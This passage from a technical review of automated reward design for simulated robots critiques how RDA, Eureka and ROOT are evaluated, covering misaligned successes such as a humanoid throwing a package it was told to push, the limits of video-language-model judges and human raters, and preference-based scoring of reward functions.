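- the dense rewards that the benchmarks' developers had written by hand
- the success check itself, used as a sparse reward

Lee and colleagues used three random seeds for each task. They recorded five videos of every trained policy and asked GPT-4.1 to rate each video four times, on a scale from 1 (completely incorrect) to 5 (fully correct). This should produce 60 ratings per task for each kind of reward. They chose GPT-4.1 over GPT-5 to reduce the risk of bias from using the same model as both designer and judge.

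GPT-4.1 could receive 50 images per query, far more than the five or eight frames in the visual reward experiments described earlier. Because a package episode ends on success, a throw that takes 50 steps would fill most of the images. The judge is therefore unlikely to have missed the throw because no frame showed it.

| Source of reward | ManiSkill alignment | ManiSkill success | HumanoidBench alignment | HumanoidBench success |
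|---|---|---|---|---|
| RDA | 0.95 | 0.90 | 0.70 | 0.42 |
| Eureka | 0.87 | 0.87 | 0.47 | 0.52 |
| Human-written, dense | 0.68 | 0.74 | 0.16 | 0.05 |
| Success check only | 0.28 | 0.17 | 0.07 | 0.00 |

Lee and colleagues give 0.25 and 0.08 for the human-written humanoid rewards in their text, but their results for individual tasks average to 0.16 and 0.05, the values in the table.

On the humanoid tasks, RDA's alignment score was 49% higher than Eureka's, but its success rate was ten percentage points lower. Lee and colleagues acknowledge the lower success rate in their results, yet conclude that RDA "matches or exceeds" Eureka's success. The project page, *RDA* (Lee, Subramanian and colleagues, 2026), also describes the two as matching on these tasks.

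### Where success and alignment diverge

The averages combine tasks with quite different results. The table below shows the four humanoid tasks and the three tabletop tasks with the largest differences in alignment.

| Task | RDA alignment | RDA success | Eureka alignment | Eureka success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Package | 0.67 | 1.00 | 0.29 | 0.95 |
| Humanoid push | 0.96 | 0.67 | 0.79 | 0.80 |
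| Door | 0.17 | 0.00 | 0.29 | 0.00 |
| Basketball | 1.00 | 0.00 | 0.50 | 0.33 |
| LiftPegUpright | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.46 | 1.00 |
| PlugCharger | 1.00 | 0.67 | 0.33 | 0.00 |
| PegInsertionSide | 0.50 | 0.67 | 0.88 | 0.99 |

The package task provides the best evidence of misaligned success. Both methods delivered the package almost every time, so a difference in delivery rates cannot explain much of the gap between 0.67 and 0.29. Lee and colleagues also print frames from the runs and describe what the robots did, so the ratings are not the only evidence of throwing.

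RDA's own search on this task shows the same separation over time. The early policy mentioned before, which moved the box with its torso, had full success but an alignment score of 0.30. Later rounds raised alignment to 0.68 while success stayed high. Lee and colleagues report the timing inconsistently. In the text, full success comes after the second round and the 0.68 score by the fourth, but in the caption they come after the first round and at the fifth. The order of events is the same in both.

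The results for individual tasks also help resolve the conflicting descriptions of the human-written package reward, because they list its success rate as 0.00. The humanoid trained on that reward therefore seems to have missed the goal, and only the one trained on Eureka's reward is an example of misaligned success.

In LiftPegUpright, Eureka's policy may also have reached the goal but not as instructed. It always succeeded, as did the policy trained on the human-written reward, but its alignment score was 0.46, compared with 0.96 for the other policy. Lee and colleagues do not describe what Eureka's arm did differently, so the low score could also be a rating error.

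Only these two of the 64 combinations of task and reward source have a success rate above 0.9 and an alignment score below 0.5. Lee and colleagues write that Eureka "frequently solves tasks through misaligned behaviors", but among their four humanoid tasks only the package task clearly supports this. Their experiment shows that misaligned success occurs and that a success rate can hide it. It cannot show how common misaligned success is in general, because it covers only sixteen tasks, most with instructions that require little beyond the goal.

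### What the alignment score measures

The alignment score depends partly on success, because GPT-4.1 is prompted to consider goal completion as well as the correctness and order of the robot's actions. A score of 1 describes an attempt that fails to achieve the goal, and a 4 requires achieving it. A humanoid that pushes the package exactly as instructed but stops short of the goal should therefore get no more than a 3.

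This matters little when policies have similar success rates, but it matters a lot for PlugCharger, where RDA's arm often inserted the charger and Eureka's never did. The difference in alignment on that task may reflect only the difference in success.

GPT-4.1 also seems to have made the opposite error, giving high scores to some failures. The scale allowed at most a 5 for a success and a 3 for a failure, so a policy that succeeded in two thirds of its videos could score no more than about 0.87. RDA's policies on PlugCharger and the humanoid push both had success rates of 0.67, but they scored 1.00 and 0.96. Those scores fit the scale only if the rated videos contained unusually few failures. On PlugCharger, the camera may not show clearly whether the charger is within 5 mm of its goal.

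On the basketball task, RDA's policy has an alignment score of 1.00, meaning every rating was a 5, but a success rate of 0.00. The success check could be at fault, but that is less likely here because Lee and colleagues observed that rewards for catching the ball kept the humanoid from exploring how to throw it into the basket. GPT-4.1 therefore probably gave full marks to a robot that caught the ball but never scored. Gumbsch and colleagues found a similar error in their reward model, which wrongly indicated that the nut was on the peg.

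The basketball task contributes more than half of RDA's advantage in alignment on the humanoid tasks. Without it, the averages are 0.60 for RDA and 0.46 for Eureka. If RDA's basketball policy had received 0.50, the same as Eureka's, the four-task averages would be 0.58 and 0.47. RDA would still be ahead, but by about half the reported margin.

#### The arithmetic of the ratings

Lee and colleagues write that they divided the average rating by 5 to put it on a scale from 0 to 1. Because the lowest rating is 1, this method cannot produce a value below 0.20. But they report 0.08 for the human-written package reward, and 19 of the 64 alignment scores in the results for individual tasks are also below 0.20, including three that are exactly zero.

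Subtracting 1 from the rating and dividing by 4 would allow a score of zero, but it does not explain why all 64 values, allowing for rounding, are multiples of 1/24. Sixty ratings converted this way would normally produce many values between those multiples. Six ratings per task would fit the pattern, as would 24 yes-or-no answers, so the published scores may come from a different procedure than the one the paper describes.

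If Lee and colleagues used the same conversion for all four kinds of reward, the choice of conversion would not change their order. But not knowing which conversion they used makes individual values hard to interpret. Eureka's 0.29 on the package task corresponds to an average rating of about 1.5 if ratings were divided by 5, or about 2.2 if they were reduced by 1 and then divided by 4. RDA's 0.67 corresponds to about 3.4 or 3.7. Either way, RDA's average is between "partially correct" and "mostly correct", so its policy improved on the throw without fully following the instruction.

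#### No human check of the judge

Lee and colleagues do not report any comparison between GPT-4.1's ratings and human ratings. The phrase "human-coded evaluation" in one of their captions refers to the success rates, which they explain elsewhere come from the benchmarks' own success checks. The phrase therefore presumably means code that people wrote rather than human ratings.

A comparison with human ratings, even a small set, would have helped, especially because RDA selects its reward functions according to what GPT-5 detects in videos, and GPT-4.1 then grades the resulting policies from videos. Eureka's search doesn't use videos. If GPT-5 and GPT-4.1 tend to make the same mistake, such as counting a catch as a completed basketball shot, RDA can select for behaviour that exploits it and receive a higher grade. Using a different model and different prompts for grading reduces this risk,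 but both models come from OpenAI and may well share some weaknesses.

### What the video analysis contributed

To find out which parts of RDA matter, Lee and colleagues started with Eureka and added RDA's components one at a time. They used only PlugCharger and the package task, and averaged the results.

| Version | Alignment | Success |
|---|---|---|
| Eureka | 0.31 | 0.50 |
| Plus training that continues from the previous round's best policy | 0.35 | 0.55 |
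| Plus trajectory analysis | 0.82 | 0.83 |
| Plus subtasks (full RDA) | 0.84 | 1.00 |

Trajectory analysis accounts for 0.47 of the 0.53 total gain in alignment. This large effect supports the view that Eureka was missing information about behaviour. But Lee and colleagues changed several things at once when they added the analysis. They gave GPT-5 images from the episodes, the values of the reward terms at individual steps and the reward code. They also prompted it to look for unintended behaviour, such as a robot completing a subtask by crawling. In the torso example, GPT-5 based its diagnosis partly on the logged contact values.

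Lee and colleagues do not report a version with the step-by-step values but no images, which would show how much the video itself contributed. They also do not report a test that gives GPT-5 the video feedback but selects candidates by success rate, which would show whether the analysis helps mainly by improving the revisions or by changing which reward function is selected.

The choice of tasks also affects the result. In the main experiment, RDA's alignment was higher than Eureka's by 0.67 on PlugCharger and by 0.38 on the package task. The average of these two gains matches the gain in the table, so nearly two thirds of the table's gain probably comes from PlugCharger, where the arm never inserted the charger with Eureka. The table therefore shows that RDA's feedback helps with both missed goals and misaligned success, but it doesn't separate the two effects.

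The benefit of subtasks is less certain. Lee and colleagues attribute the increase in success, from 0.83 without subtasks to 1.00 with them, mainly to PlugCharger. But in the main experiment, full RDA's success rates on the two tasks were 0.67 and 1.00, which average to 0.83, the same as the version without subtasks. The number of candidates might explain why full RDA scored higher in this comparison. Its scores here match those from a separate test with eight candidates per round, whereas the main PlugCharger runs used four.

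In that separate test, RDA evidently needed several reward functions to choose from, even with good feedback. With one candidate per round, average alignment on the two tasks was 0.46 and average success was 0.20. Alignment and success rose to 0.58 and 0.51 with two candidates, 0.74 and 0.90 with four, and 0.84 and 1.00 with eight.

Continuing from an earlier policy also makes it harder to attribute behaviour to a single reward function. A humanoid that learned to use both hands in the third round might keep doing so in the fifth, even if a policy trained from scratch on the fifth reward would not learn to. *Agentic Robot Creation through Generation, Verification, and Revision* (2026) avoids this in its own Eureka-style comparison by training every candidate from scratch. It also uses GPT-6 Astra, a much newer model than GPT-5, but runs only two rounds of two candidates. Stronger models may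 write better rewards or diagnose faults more accurately, so the gap between RDA and Eureka could be a different size today.

### Both systems were asked for success

The prompts further complicate the comparison. In both RDA and their version of Eureka, Lee and colleagues tell GPT-5 to write a reward that "maximizes the likelihood of task success" and includes a large bonus for success. Unlike the original Eureka's prompt, both also include the code for the success check. Neither reward-writing prompt emphasises how the robot should act, although both contain the instruction itself.

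RDA's other prompts do mention it. The prompt for rewording subtasks calls for "more natural and goal-aligned behavior", and its worked example is a humanoid that crawls towards a package when it should walk. That example involves lifting the package onto a table, so it does not reveal the answer to the pushing task. But Eureka's prompts contain nothing similar, so RDA is better prepared for this kind of fault.

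A fairer test of the video feedback would give Eureka the same warning about unintended behaviour, along with its usual statistics. GPT-5 might then write contact requirements into the reward without seeing a video. But a warning alone would not reveal that the humanoid was leaning on the box, and the package results suggest that such information is valuable.

### When numbers were nearly enough

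On the tabletop tasks, Eureka, without any videos, did almost as well as RDA. Their alignment scores were equal on six of the 12 tasks, while RDA scored higher on four and Eureka on two. RDA's average lead of 0.08 comes entirely from LiftPegUpright and PlugCharger. Across the other ten tasks, Eureka averages 0.96 and RDA 0.94.

Eureka was clearly better at inserting a peg from the side, scoring higher on both alignment and success. Lee and colleagues acknowledge that numerical feedback seems sufficient for simpler manipulation tasks. A designer working on such tasks might reasonably start with Eureka and use video analysis only if the robot fails or behaves strangely.

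Lee and colleagues attribute the larger gap on the humanoid tasks to greater complexity and longer duration, but the instructions also differ. For ManiSkill they used the official task descriptions, and the one for PlugCharger specifies little beyond the goal. A robot has many more ways to violate the detailed package instruction while still reaching the target. Repeating the tabletop tasks with requirements such as inserting the charger gently would show whether Eureka does well because the tasks are short or because the instructions contain so few requirements.

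## Scoring behaviour by video judge, human rater and simulator measurement

The alignment scores for the Reward Design Agent came from one *video judge*, a vision-language model that rated videos, and nobody compared its ratings with human ones. Researchers can also have people rate the videos, or compute a score from the simulator's record of positions, speeds and contacts. Each method uses different information about an episode, so the same policy can score well on one and badly on another.

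| Method | What it can detect | How it tends to err |
|---|---|---|
| Video judge | Visible behaviour, such as posture and which object moved | Misreads speed, force and fine contact, and often counts an unclear attempt as a success |
| Human rater | Visible behaviour, including breaches of norms that nobody wrote down | Raters disagree, cannot see force directly and are too slow to watch every episode |
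| Simulator measurement | Positions, speeds, timing and contacts at every step | Covers only what someone has turned into a formula, and the formula may be a poor one |

### Three scores for the same gaits

In *ROOT*, Sadikoglu, Taparia and colleagues (2026) used all three methods on policies trained with generated rewards. Their system, also called ROOT, searches for reward code much as Eureka does, but keeps a record of every attempt, including the failed ones. Each record holds the reward code, the trained policy, its statistics and a description that Gemini 3.1 Pro generates from videos of the robot. Before each new attempt, language models use these records to select which earlier reward to return to and what to change.

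Their example of the problem is a four-legged robot instructed to trot, which means moving diagonally opposite legs together. The robot might instead pull itself along with its front legs and drag its hind legs, while still earning a high reward for moving forward. Sadikoglu and colleagues call this mismatch the *behavioral gap*. With the subscripts left out, they define it as

Δ(r; T) = E[d(τ, T)].

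Here r is the reward function, T is the task, and τ is a trajectory of the policy trained on r. The function d measures how far a trajectory departs from what the user intended, and E is the average over the policy's trajectories. This average distance is similar to the scoring function S from the design problem, except that lower is better. The video, human and simulator scores are all proxies for d, which is a person's unwritten criterion.

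The seven tasks use four simulated robots. The four-legged Unitree Go2 has to trot, pace (move the legs on one side together) or canter (a three-beat run). Ant has to crawl sideways like a crab or creep forward like a spider. Hopper and HalfCheetah only have to move forward as fast as possible. The five gait tasks are mostly about how the robot moves, so they are useful for testing how manner is scored. But they have no separate success check, which makes them unsuitable for counting misaligned successes.

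For trotting and pacing, Sadikoglu and colleagues compute an accuracy from the simulator's data:

A = 100 × S × V × C × M.

S stands for survival, V for how well the robot keeps to a commanded speed of 0.5 m/s, C for how well its foot contacts match the gait, and M for smoothness. For the canter, accuracy is the share of gait cycles with the right three-beat pattern, multiplied by survival. For Ant, accuracy mainly measures how well the foot contacts match the target pattern while the robot is moving.

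The video scores come from three other vision-language models, Seed 2.1 Turbo, Gemma 4 31B and GLM-4.6V. Each model receives the task description, videos from the left, the right and above, and simulator data on whether the robot fell or flipped over. It gives two ratings from 1 to 5, one for posture and style and one for limb coordination. The published score is the average of all these ratings.

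Sadikoglu and colleagues compared ROOT with Eureka, Text2Reward, Language to Rewards, CARD and LAPP. CARD uses comparisons between trajectories to improve reward code, and LAPP learns a reward from a language model's preferences between trajectories. The table shows three of the seven tasks, and its last column gives each method's average video score over all seven.

| Method | Trot: video | Trot: accuracy | Canter: video | Canter: accuracy | Crab: video | Crab: accuracy | Average video score |
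|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ROOT | 4.67 | 86.8% | 3.61 | 70.5% | 4.44 | 47.7% | 4.14 |
| Language to Rewards | 4.61 | 9.8% | 2.22 | 1.4% | 3.67 | 32.3% | 3.56 |
| LAPP | 3.94 | 0.0% | 3.22 | 70.8% | 3.39 | 31.2% | 3.48 |
| CARD | 4.67 | 79.5% | 3.50 | 19.1% | 2.56 | 1.4% | 3.47 |
| Text2Reward | 4.50 | 78.1% | 2.72 | 67.8% | 2.72 | 65.2% | 3.33 |
| Eureka | 4.67 | 79.6% | 2.78 | 0.8% | 2.56 | 1.8% | 3.16 |

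ROOT has the highest average video score, but it leads alone on only two tasks, the canter and the crab-crawl, and ties for first on four others. Taking the best baseline on each task separately would give an average of 4.03, so ROOT's advantage comes mostly from doing reasonably well on every task. The published spread in accuracy covers several episodes of one selected policy, not repeated searches, so a method could have done well because of one lucky search.

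### Why a 4.61 can go with 9.8%

On the trot task, the video judges gave Language to Rewards 4.61 and ROOT 4.67, but Language to Rewards had an accuracy of only 9.8%, compared with 86.8% for ROOT. All the video scores are multiples of 1/18, which is consistent with three judges each giving two ratings to each of three episodes. If so, the two trot scores differ by one point in one judge's ratings. Language to Rewards also had the highest average video score of the five baselines, although its accuracy did not exceed 35% on any of the five gaits.

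Sadikoglu and colleagues cite similar results for LAPP as evidence that video scores alone cannot establish correct coordination. The warning is sensible, but an accuracy of 9.8% does not establish that the coordination was wrong either. The accuracy is the product of four numbers, so it is about 9.8% if each is 0.56, and also if three are 0.95 and the fourth is 0.11. A robot with an excellent diagonal gait could therefore get that result by moving at the wrong speed.

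The video judges may have been right to rate such a robot highly, because the description of the trot asks for "steady forward velocity" without giving a number. A steady trot well below 0.5 m/s would satisfy the description and still lose most of its accuracy. The values of S, V, C and M for this policy would show whether the judges overlooked a bad gait or the formula penalised a good one.

LAPP's accuracy on the same task rounds to 0.0%, so at least one of the four factors was below 0.15. The judges had the simulator's data on falls and still gave the robot 3.94, so the explanation is probably speed, contact or smoothness rather than survival.

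The measures also disagree in the other direction. Text2Reward has the highest accuracy for the crab-crawl, but its video score is only 2.72. The description asks Ant to keep its body low and stable, so a robot could match the contact pattern with a posture that doesn't look much like a crab's. The contact measurement may also be wrong, because its fallback rule can register a landing for a foot that never lands. For the Ant and canter tasks, the program counts a foot as touching the ground when it is less than 5 cm high. If this finds contact for fewer than half the feet, the program instead counts a foot as touching the ground when it is in the lowest 30% of its own range of heights.

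The scores agree better on large failures. When Sadikoglu and colleagues removed ROOT's records of earlier attempts, average accuracy on the two Ant tasks and the canter fell from 51% to 11%, and the average video score fell from 3.98 to 2.80. Removing the video feedback as well lowered these averages to 2% and 1.84. A video judge therefore seems able to detect when a robot's movement is nothing like a canter, even if it cannot reliably tell a good canter from a fair one.

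Sadikoglu and colleagues also ran a trotting policy on a physical Go2 and reported each measurement from that test separately. ROOT's policy moved the joints less abruptly than the manufacturer's controller and kept a more consistent rhythm between diagonal legs. But the manufacturer's controller came closer to landing those legs at the same moment, which defines a trot. With only seven or eight trials per controller, small differences may be due to chance. Still, the separate measurements show what each controller does better, which a single combined score would have hidden.

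### What the human comparisons add

Sadikoglu and colleagues asked people about the crab-crawl, the spider-creep and the canter. Raters read the task description and watched two videos, one of ROOT's policy and one of a baseline's, labelled A and B in random order. They chose the one that better matched the description or indicated no clear distinction. The published preference for ROOT is

W / (W + L),

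where W is the number of judgments in favour of ROOT and L the number in favour of a baseline. The calculation leaves out ties and pools all the baselines for a task. The result was between 51% and 63%, depending on the task.

This is weak support for ROOT. The text does not give the number of raters or judgments. If the judgments are independent, about 60 are enough to distinguish 63% from an even split, but distinguishing 51% would take nearly 10,000. The percentages also leave out ties, so they don't show how often people saw no difference. For example, 51 wins, 49 losses and 100 ties give the same 51% as 51 wins and 49 losses with no ties.

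The video judges favoured ROOT much more strongly, rating it 0.7 to 1.5 points above the average baseline on these three tasks. A lead that large on a five-point scale should win more than 51% to 63% of comparisons, so the video judges' scores may exaggerate differences that people found small.

In the pooled judgments on the Ant tasks, people preferred ROOT, although one of the five baselines had higher contact accuracy on each task. Sadikoglu and colleagues take this as a sign that contact accuracy misses part of what people perceive, but the pooled result does not show that people disagreed with the contact measure. A rater who always chose the more accurate policy would also have preferred ROOT in four out of five pairings, or 80% of judgments if every baseline appeared equally often. Showing disagreement would require the judgments from the crab-crawl pairs in which ROOT faced Text2Reward.

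A preference also doesn't show that either robot followed the instruction. ROOT could win every comparison on the canter because its robot stumbles less than the others, even if it never canters.

Better procedures can make human judgments more dependable. In *RobotArena ∞* (2025), participants had to describe what each robot did before choosing between them, and had to judge at least eight of ten easy pairs correctly in a quiz, which excludes people clicking at random. But careful raters still disagree. *RoboWorM* (2026) reports that two people gave identical scores in 53.6% of 8,093 ratings of physical realism in computer-generated robot videos, though this measure counts even neighbouring scores as disagreement. Even so, a video judge that differs from one person's rating may be no less reliable than a second person.

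### How well video judges recognise success

The simplest question for a video judge is whether the robot succeeded. In *FailBench*, Navasardyan, Danielyan and Davtyan (2026) asked 13 models this question about 2,197 recorded attempts from 14 sources. They report balanced accuracy, which is the average of two rates: the share of successes a model recognises and the share of failures it recognises. Guessing gives 0.50. The best model, Gemini 3 Flash, reached 0.77. Gemma 4 31B, one of the three judges in the ROOT experiments, reached 0.75.

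The models did well when the outcome was clear from which object had moved. On assembly tasks, where success depends on contact between parts, none exceeded 0.60. When the evidence was ambiguous, they tended to answer "success", and more reasoning did not correct this. Cropping the video to the area that decides the outcome improved the best model by only about two percentage points.

Other tests had similar results. In *OSCAR* (2026), GPT-5 agreed with human labels on 78 of 100 clips of real robots, half of them successes. In *VISOR*, Saurabh, Valle and colleagues (2026) first tried six models on a small set of videos, and the four open ones labelled every video a success. They continued with only the other two, Gemini 2.5 Flash and GPT-4.1, which was also the judge for the Reward Design Agent. They also found that a model's uncertainty had little relation to whether it was right. Sending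 only the uncertain cases to a person would therefore miss many errors.

These results also matter for judging how a robot performs a task, because a judge that cannot detect whether a gripper is holding an object will also have trouble detecting whether two hands stayed on a package.

### Physics, speed and force

Fewer tests measure anything beyond success. In *RoboJudge* (Ma, Qi and colleagues, 2026), people rated 800 AI-generated videos from 1 to 5, and 29 models rated the same videos. GPT-5.5's ratings correlated with the human ratings at 0.73 for instruction alignment but only 0.49 for physical plausibility. The best existing model on physical plausibility, Gemini 3.7 Flash, reached 0.61.

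The higher figure, for instruction alignment, is only limited evidence that the models can judge how a task is carried out, because Ma, Qi and colleagues define instruction alignment as the right hand or gripper acting on the right object and reaching the goal. They assess contact, grasping and the response to force under physical plausibility, where the models did worse. The videos also contain faults that a simulator does not produce, such as hands that vanish, so the correlations may not hold for videos of trained policies.

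Video judges did better in *H2R-Bench* (2026), where scores averaged over several models correlated with human scores at 0.79 to 0.88 on four measures of generated robot videos. The models gave structured answers for individual items, and a program converted these into scores. The videos and measures differ from those in *RoboJudge*, so the structure may not explain the better results, but breaking a judgment into specific questions is easy enough to be worth trying.

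Giving the judge more frames may not help much. In *RoboJudge*, GPT-5.5's overall correlation was 0.62 at two, four and eight frames per second. At these rates, the judge seems to be limited by what it can work out from the frames.

Video models are particularly weak at estimating speed. *Speed in the Blind Spot* (2026) tested whether models could sort another vehicle's speed into three classes from driving videos. The best score was 43.3%, compared with 33.3% for guessing, and adding frames did not systematically improve the results. Marking the vehicle in every frame did not help either, so the models were probably not just losing track of it. The test did not use robot videos, and newer models may do better, but the results give little reason to trust a video judge to check a requirement such as pushing a package at 0.4 m/s.

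A moving camera may make this harder. The camera in ROOT's videos follows the robot, so the robot stays near the centre of the picture at any speed. The prompt therefore tells the judges to assess the robot's movement relative to the floor. But in *Stress Tests REVEAL Fragile Temporal and Visual Grounding in Video-Language Models* (2026), even the strongest models tested, including Gemini 2.5 Pro, identified basic camera movements 15% to 20% of the time, barely better than chance.

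Images may not contain the information needed to judge force. A fridge door and a cabinet door can swing along similar paths but need different amounts of force to open. Tristram, Killeen and Navab (2026), in *Can Visual World Models See Force?*, tested whether image, video and robot models represent force internally. Using recordings with synchronised force measurements, they kept each model fixed and trained a small linear formula to predict the force from the model's internal features.

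The formulas detected contact better than chance but estimated its strength poorly. The best one explained 17% of the variation in force during contact. Contact was also hard to detect on the larger of the two datasets, where a randomly chosen moment of contact received a higher predicted force than a moment without contact 71% to 76% of the time, depending on the model. Using the average force for each task, without any video, gave 68%.

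A linear formula may miss information that a model could use nonlinearly, and Tristram and colleagues did not ask the models to judge videos, so their results do not give an error rate for video judges. They do make it doubtful that a judge could tell a gentle push from a firm one when both look the same. After further training on force labels, one video model explained 23% of the variation on the larger dataset, up from 10%, which suggests that the problem is partly a lack of suitable training data.

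*R2S-Eval* (2026) prompts a model to compare two robots on four criteria, including "Force / Effort Control", using only text descriptions of the videos. If the descriptions contain no information about force, the model has no basis for comparing the robots on that criterion.

### More success and rougher motion

Simulator data can reveal changes in how a robot performs a task without a video judge. Two Stanford University students used such data in a 2025 course project on generated rewards. Because this was coursework on two simulated tasks, the numbers are best taken as an illustration. A robot arm had to pick up an object and place it at a target in one task, and slide an object to a target in the other. GPT-4o wrote the rewards, either in a single attempt or with Eureka-style revisions.

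The students recorded the success rate and two measures of rough motion. An *action violation* is a step on which the motor command exceeds a set limit. A *jerk violation* is a step on which the command changes by more than a set limit from the previous step. The students acknowledge that neither measures force.

They then tried several ways to make the policies safer, including a penalty for moving away from a reference policy that had learned from success alone. On the pick-and-place task, this penalty raised success from 52% to 93%, but it also raised jerk violations from 24.4% to 57.5%. In videos, the students also saw larger, more aggressive corrections.

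| Pick-and-place reward | Success | Jerk violations | Correlation of reward with success |
|---|---|---|---|
| Revised reward | 52% | 24.4% | 0.96 |
| With penalty for leaving the reference policy | 93% | 57.5% | 0.72 |
| With penalties for rough motion | 3% | 0.1% | 0.99 |

The rougher motion is not clearly a misaligned success. The students treated the object as fragile, but the task goal was only to place it at the target. The policy broke an instruction only if careful handling counts as an unstated norm.

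The last column, which the students call "alignment", is the correlation between an episode's total reward and whether the episode succeeded, so it doesn't measure how the robot moves. It can expose a reward that doesn't favour success. On the sliding task, the first reward had a correlation of 0.28 and a success rate of 14%, and revision raised these to 0.87 and 64%. But it cannot detect misaligned success. If a humanoid throws the package in every successful episode and earns more reward in those episodes than in the failures, the correlation is high. If it throws the package onto the target every time, the correlation cannot be calculated, because every episode succeeds.

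Averaging over all episodes can also make a failing policy look careful. In the last row of the table, the motion is very smooth by this measure, but the arm almost never places the object.

The same mixing affects the comparison between 24.4% and 57.5%. If all episodes were equally long and the failed ones contained no jerk violations, the successful episodes would have violation rates of about 47% before the change and 62% after it. The motion would still be rougher, but by 15 percentage points instead of 33. The students' averages do not show how much of the increase comes from rougher successes and how much from more successes.

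### Reporting a finished policy

The first remedy is to score the goal and the manner separately, and to report the manner score only for successful episodes. The following example uses invented numbers for two policies, each tested for 100 episodes on the package task.

| Policy | Delivered | Delivered and pushed as instructed | Alignment among deliveries |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 95 | 19 | 20% |
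| B | 20 | 19 | 95% |

Policies A and B each reach the target as instructed in 19 episodes, so a score that combines success and manner cannot distinguish them. But policy A has 76 misaligned successes, in which the package reaches the target but not as instructed, and policy B has 1. Policy A usually throws the package, so it needs a different reward. Policy B pushes it properly but needs to reach the target more often.

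A report of alignment among successes should also give the success rate and the number of successes. Policy B pushed properly in 19 of 20 successful episodes, but with so few episodes, the true share could plausibly be as low as 75%. Policy B may also have succeeded only from easy starting positions, where pushing properly takes little skill.

Scoring quality separately from success can change which policy looks best. In *Evaluating Uncertainty and Quality of Vision-Language-Action-enabled Robots* (2025), people rated the quality of successful episodes. The model SpatialVLA had the higher success rate on two tasks, and π0 led on the other two. SpatialVLA scored higher on quality overall, with between 43.5% and 69.1% of its successes rated high, depending on the task. Saurabh and colleagues' automatic judge also separates the two scores. It first classifies whether the robot succeeded, then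 rates only the successes as high, medium or low quality.

Researchers should compare a video judge with human raters on episodes from the same robot, task and camera before relying on it. General benchmark results are not enough, because Lee, Wagenmaker and colleagues found that accuracy varied considerably between robots and scenes. Correlation with human ratings is not enough either, because a judge that always gives one point too many can correlate perfectly with those ratings and still pass policies that people would fail.

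For a yes-or-no question, such as whether the robot threw the package, the human labels also make it possible to correct the judge's count. Let h be the share of real throws that the judge flags, f the share of proper pushes that it wrongly flags, and q the share of all successful episodes that it flags. The estimated share of throws is then

(q − f) / (h − f).

Suppose the judge flags 30% of the successes and wrongly flags 10% of proper pushes. If it catches 80% of throws, the estimated share of successes that are throws is 29%. If it catches only 40%, the estimate is 67%. The same flag rate can therefore mean that the policy throws occasionally or that it usually does. The human-labelled sample has to contain enough throws to estimate h, the share the judge catches, so a few dozen random episodes may not be enough if throws are rare.

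When the simulator records the relevant quantity, measuring it is better than asking a judge to estimate it. For the package, a program can separately report its highest speed, the share of its movement during which both hands were on it, and the largest contact force, each with its unit. Readers who disagree with a threshold can then apply another. Human raters and video judges can concentrate on whether the push was smooth and whether the humanoid did anything strange that nobody thought to measure.

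## Comparing a reward function with human preferences

Scoring a finished policy shows that a reward favours throwing only after somebody has trained a robot on it. Designers can also test the reward function itself, using trajectories they already have:

1. They collect pairs of recorded trajectories.
2. They ask people which trajectory in each pair follows the instruction better.
3. A program computes the return of both trajectories under the reward function.
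4. The program counts how often the trajectory that people chose has the higher return.

Comparing a reward function with human preferences takes very little computing if the recordings contain every variable that the reward code uses. A search can therefore use this comparison to discard weak candidates before training, as Ma, Subramanian and colleagues (2025) do in *Automated Reward Design for Gran Turismo*.

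### The Trajectory Alignment Coefficient

Muslimani, Johnstonbaugh and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Improving Reward Design in RL*, summarise the comparison in one number, the Trajectory Alignment Coefficient (TAC). It is a standard rank correlation, Kendall's tau-b:

σ = (P − Q) / √((P + Q + X₀)(P + Q + Y₀))

P is the number of pairs that the reward and the people rank the same way, and Q is the number they rank in opposite ways. X₀ is the number of pairs tied only under the reward, and Y₀ is the number tied only in the people's judgment. The coefficient is 1 if the two rankings agree on every pair and −1 if they disagree on every pair. Without ties it is (P − Q) / (P + Q), so a reward that agrees with the people on half of the pairs scores 0.

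In their example, a safe drive has a return of 10, staying parked has 0 and a crash has −50. A fourth option is a driver who drives safely nine times out of ten and otherwise crashes. The average return for this option is 0.9 × 10 − 0.1 × 50 = 4, so it ranks above staying parked under the reward function, but most people would rather stay parked. The reward ranking matches people's preferences on the other five pairs, so the coefficient is (5 − 1) / 6, or about 0.67.

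Multiplying every reward by a positive number leaves the coefficient unchanged. Potential-based shaping also leaves it unchanged, but only if both trajectories in a pair start from the same state. Suppose Φ, the potential assigned to each state, is minus the package's distance to the target. If the package starts 1.5 m from the target in one trajectory and 2.5 m away in the other, shaping adds 1 more to the second trajectory's total reward than to the first's, whatever the robot does.

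### Two studies with practitioners

Muslimani and colleagues tested the coefficient with 11 reinforcement-learning practitioners, using a version of the grid world from Singh and colleagues, in which a creature cannot eat while it is thirsty. The participants saw an expert's ranking of 12 trajectories, with videos, and then repeatedly chose between two reward functions. They picked the one that trained better policies 65% of the time when given only the functions to compare, 93% when also given the coefficient, and 95% when given the coefficient and a plot of the rankings. Their average workload rating on a seven-point scale was 3.2 with the functions alone, 2.0 with the coefficient, and 1.8 with the coefficient and the plot.

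The "expert" ranking came from the task's own evaluation metric, the number of steps without hunger. The same metric determined which reward had trained the better policies. The study therefore shows that practitioners find the coefficient useful when the ranking it uses is correct, but it did not test whether human judgments produce a correct ranking.

A follow-up by Muslimani, Du and colleagues (2026), *The Trajectory Alignment Coefficient in Two Acts*, used real human judgments and a harder task, Lunar Lander, in which a simulated spacecraft has to land on a pad between two flags. One of the researchers compared 148 pairs of videos without seeing any rewards or other measurements. Eleven practitioners then looked at 15 of these pairs and set the weights of eight reward terms. All eleven could see the returns their weights gave the trajectories, and six also received the coefficient.

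Policies trained on the final rewards landed on the pad in 63% of test episodes for the group with the coefficient and 20% for the group without it. The difference was statistically significant (p = 0.042, one-sided), but the groups were very small. In the group without the coefficient, four of the five participants had a success rate of zero and the fifth had 99%.

The results for individual reward functions show that a higher coefficient does not always mean a better policy:

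| Lunar Lander reward | TAC | Landings on the pad |
|---|---|---|
| The environment's default | 0.62 | 100% |
| Participant with TAC feedback | 0.62 | 100% |
| Participant without TAC feedback | 0.68 | 0% |
| Participant with TAC feedback | 0.73 | 17% |
| Participant with TAC feedback | 0.81 | 99% |

One likely reason is that the 148 pairs did not only compare successes with failures. When both spacecraft landed on the pad, the expert preferred the more efficient landing, and when both failed, the expert preferred a quick crash to one that wasted fuel by hovering first. A reward function can therefore match more of the expert's preferences by ranking failures sensibly and still be too hard to learn from.

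### Ten pairs for the package

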